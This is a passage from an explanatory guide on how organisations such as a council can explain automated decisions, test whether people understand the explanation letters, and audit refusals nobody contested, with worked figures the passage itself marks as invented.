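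Gaming is a risk when people can fake a fact and the organisation can't check it. If the council approved anyone who wrote "urgent" on the form, publishing that rule would be foolish. But someone who pays off a debt after a refusal hasn't gamed the system, because she has become a better risk. The council can safely publish its £1,400 limit because it checks bank statements. If a system depends heavily on facts that anyone could fake, the council should fix the system, since some applicants will work out what to fake even if the rules aren't published.

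The strongest argument for secrecy is that a competitor could collect thousands of detailed explanations and use them to reconstruct a model that was expensive to build. That may justify limiting bulk access, but not hiding from Leila which of her own payments counted as income. In the EU, a company that claims a trade secret must let an authority or court weigh the claim. *AI opacity in the financial industry and how to break it* describes how financial firms can use complex laws to protect automated decisions from scrutiny. An organisation that withholds something should therefore write down what harm it expects and who would cause it.

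Cost is the hardest objection to dismiss, especially for small organisations. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) estimates that reading the new guidance will cost each organisation £111. It also lists larger costs without estimating them, including supplier checks, fairness testing, record keeping and handling people's requests, but attributes most of these to the law rather than the guidance.

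The ICO also points out that when an automated decision goes wrong, it often harms the person instead of the organisation. An organisation that looks only at its own budget will therefore spend too little on explanations. A small organisation can still save money by using a simpler system, which is cheaper to explain.

### The ICO's review of the first year

The ICO consulted 56 organisations about the guidance during its first year. *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI'* (Hackston, 2021), written by an ICO policy officer, reports that the organisations found it useful and of high quality. They also thought it was too long, and that parts of it suited large organisations better than small ones or those without technical staff. The ICO published a short summary and promised to add case studies.

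This is useful feedback about the document, but it is only limited evidence of whether the guidance works. The ICO asked organisations that make decisions, and Hackston gives no evidence on whether their customers understood more or caught more mistakes. The consultation on the draft had the same limit. In it, 24 of 31 respondents said the five contextual factors matched their experience, but they were mostly describing what they thought other people wanted.

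### Testing whether people understand

A better test is to ask people to use the explanation. In their study of the employment algorithm, Schmude and colleagues had people explain it in their own words and apply what they had learned, because people don't always know that they have misunderstood. The council could give people a realistic letter and ask:

- What was the main reason for the refusal?
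- Which records did the council use?
- If one of them was wrong, what would you do, and by when?
- Here are your bank statements. Would you accept this decision or challenge it?

Only some of the letters should contain a mistake, so that the council can tell whether people are spotting errors or just challenging everything.

Suppose the council tests two layouts on 200 people each, chosen at random. (All the figures from here on are invented.) With the old layout, 108 people (54%) can name the main reason. With the new one, 142 people (71%) can. The difference is 17 percentage points, but another 400 people would give a slightly different answer. The council can work out the uncertainty like this:

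1. For each layout, multiply the share who were right by the share who were wrong, and divide by 200. This gives 0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 200 = 0.00124 and 0.71 × 0.29 ÷ 200 = 0.00103.
2. Add the two results and take the square root, which gives about 0.048, or 4.8 points. This is the standard error.
3. Multiply it by 1.96, which gives about 9 points either way.

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 8 to 26 points. The new layout is almost certainly better on this question, though perhaps only by 8 points. With 50 people per layout and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −2 to 36, and the council couldn't rule out that the old layout was just as good.

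An organisation comparing explanation layouts should decide how many people to test before it starts. With 200 people per layout, it would have only about an even chance of detecting a true difference of ten points. In the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the researchers planned for an 80% chance of detecting the effect they were looking for, and used a stricter threshold for statistical significance because they were making several comparisons.

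Even with the new layout, 29% of people can't name the main reason, so the council has more work to do. It should also check the other questions before switching, because in the FCA's experiment, people who saw the algorithm's factors were much better at naming the most important one but worse at noticing when the algorithm had ignored something.

### Counting the errors that nobody challenged

The council needs to look at its own refusals, including the ones that nobody contested, to see what people do when they have lost real money, because a test with volunteers can't show that.

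Suppose the council refuses 1,000 applications. Sixty people contest the decision, and reviewers overturn 15 of those refusals. The council then has independent reviewers recheck a random sample of the other 940, and they find that 12% of the sampled refusals were wrong.

| | Refusals | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contested | 60 | 15 |
| Not contested | 940 | About 113 |
| Total | 1,000 | About 128 |

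If the council looked only at complaints, it would see that 6% of people contested a refusal and that it reversed just 1.5% of its decisions. But about 13% of the refusals were wrong, and people challenged fewer than one in eight of those. The 113 people who were wrongly refused and did not challenge the decision lost £400 each, about £45,000 in total. That money stayed in the council's budget, so the finance department would not have noticed a problem.

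The council's complaint rate could be low because its explanations are good and its decisions are right, or because people can't tell that a decision is wrong, miss the deadline or don't think anyone will listen. The ICO lists insufficient explanation and unclear routes to challenge among the things that stop people contesting decisions.

A good explanation can even increase complaints. Suppose that after the council adopts the new layout, 110 of the next 1,000 people contest their refusals and reviewers overturn 45. An audit finds that 9% of the other 890 refusals, or about 80, were wrong. Complaints have nearly doubled, but people are now catching 45 of 125 errors, or 36%, compared with 12% before. The share of errors that people catch is a much better measure than the number of complaints. Other things may have changed too, so the fairest comparison would be to send each person one of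 the two layouts at random during the same months.

The audit has weaknesses. If the reviewers checked 200 of the uncontested refusals and found 24 wrong, the number of wrong refusals among all 940 could plausibly be from about 70 to 155. Reviewers who read only the file will also miss what only the applicant knows, such as that a payment was a loan from her sister, so they should phone people in the sample and ask about the facts. They can also ask those with a wrong refusal why they didn't contest it. If most say they didn't understand the reason, the letter should explain it more clearly. If they say they couldn't face another form, the council should make it easier to appeal.

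Nobody can find out whether some decisions, such as the refusal of Nadia's loan, were right. The lender can still check for errors such as wrong records, misapplied rules and explanations that give reasons the system didn't use.

### What to record and when to choose again

Alongside the ranking and the reasons for it, the team should record:

- the versions of the model and the letter that it tested;
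- who took part in the tests, how many there were and what they got wrong;
- how often the stated reason passed the rerun checks;
- the estimated share of errors that people caught, with its range, and separately for groups that may find it harder to complain;
- anything it withheld, the harm it expected and who agreed;
- what the supplier has promised to provide.

It should choose again if any of these things happen:

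- The model, a threshold, a source of data or the supplier changes.
- Staff start using the results for something new.
- The law or the regulator's guidance changes.
- Fewer than an agreed share of people, perhaps 65%, can name the main reason.
- The share of errors that people catch falls, or is much lower for one group.
- Callers keep asking a question that the letter should have answered.
- A year has passed.

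Someone outside the team that runs the system should be responsible for this list and have the power to stop the letters. A team that has to report its own failures will be tempted to wait for another month of figures, while the council keeps sending refusals that people can't check.
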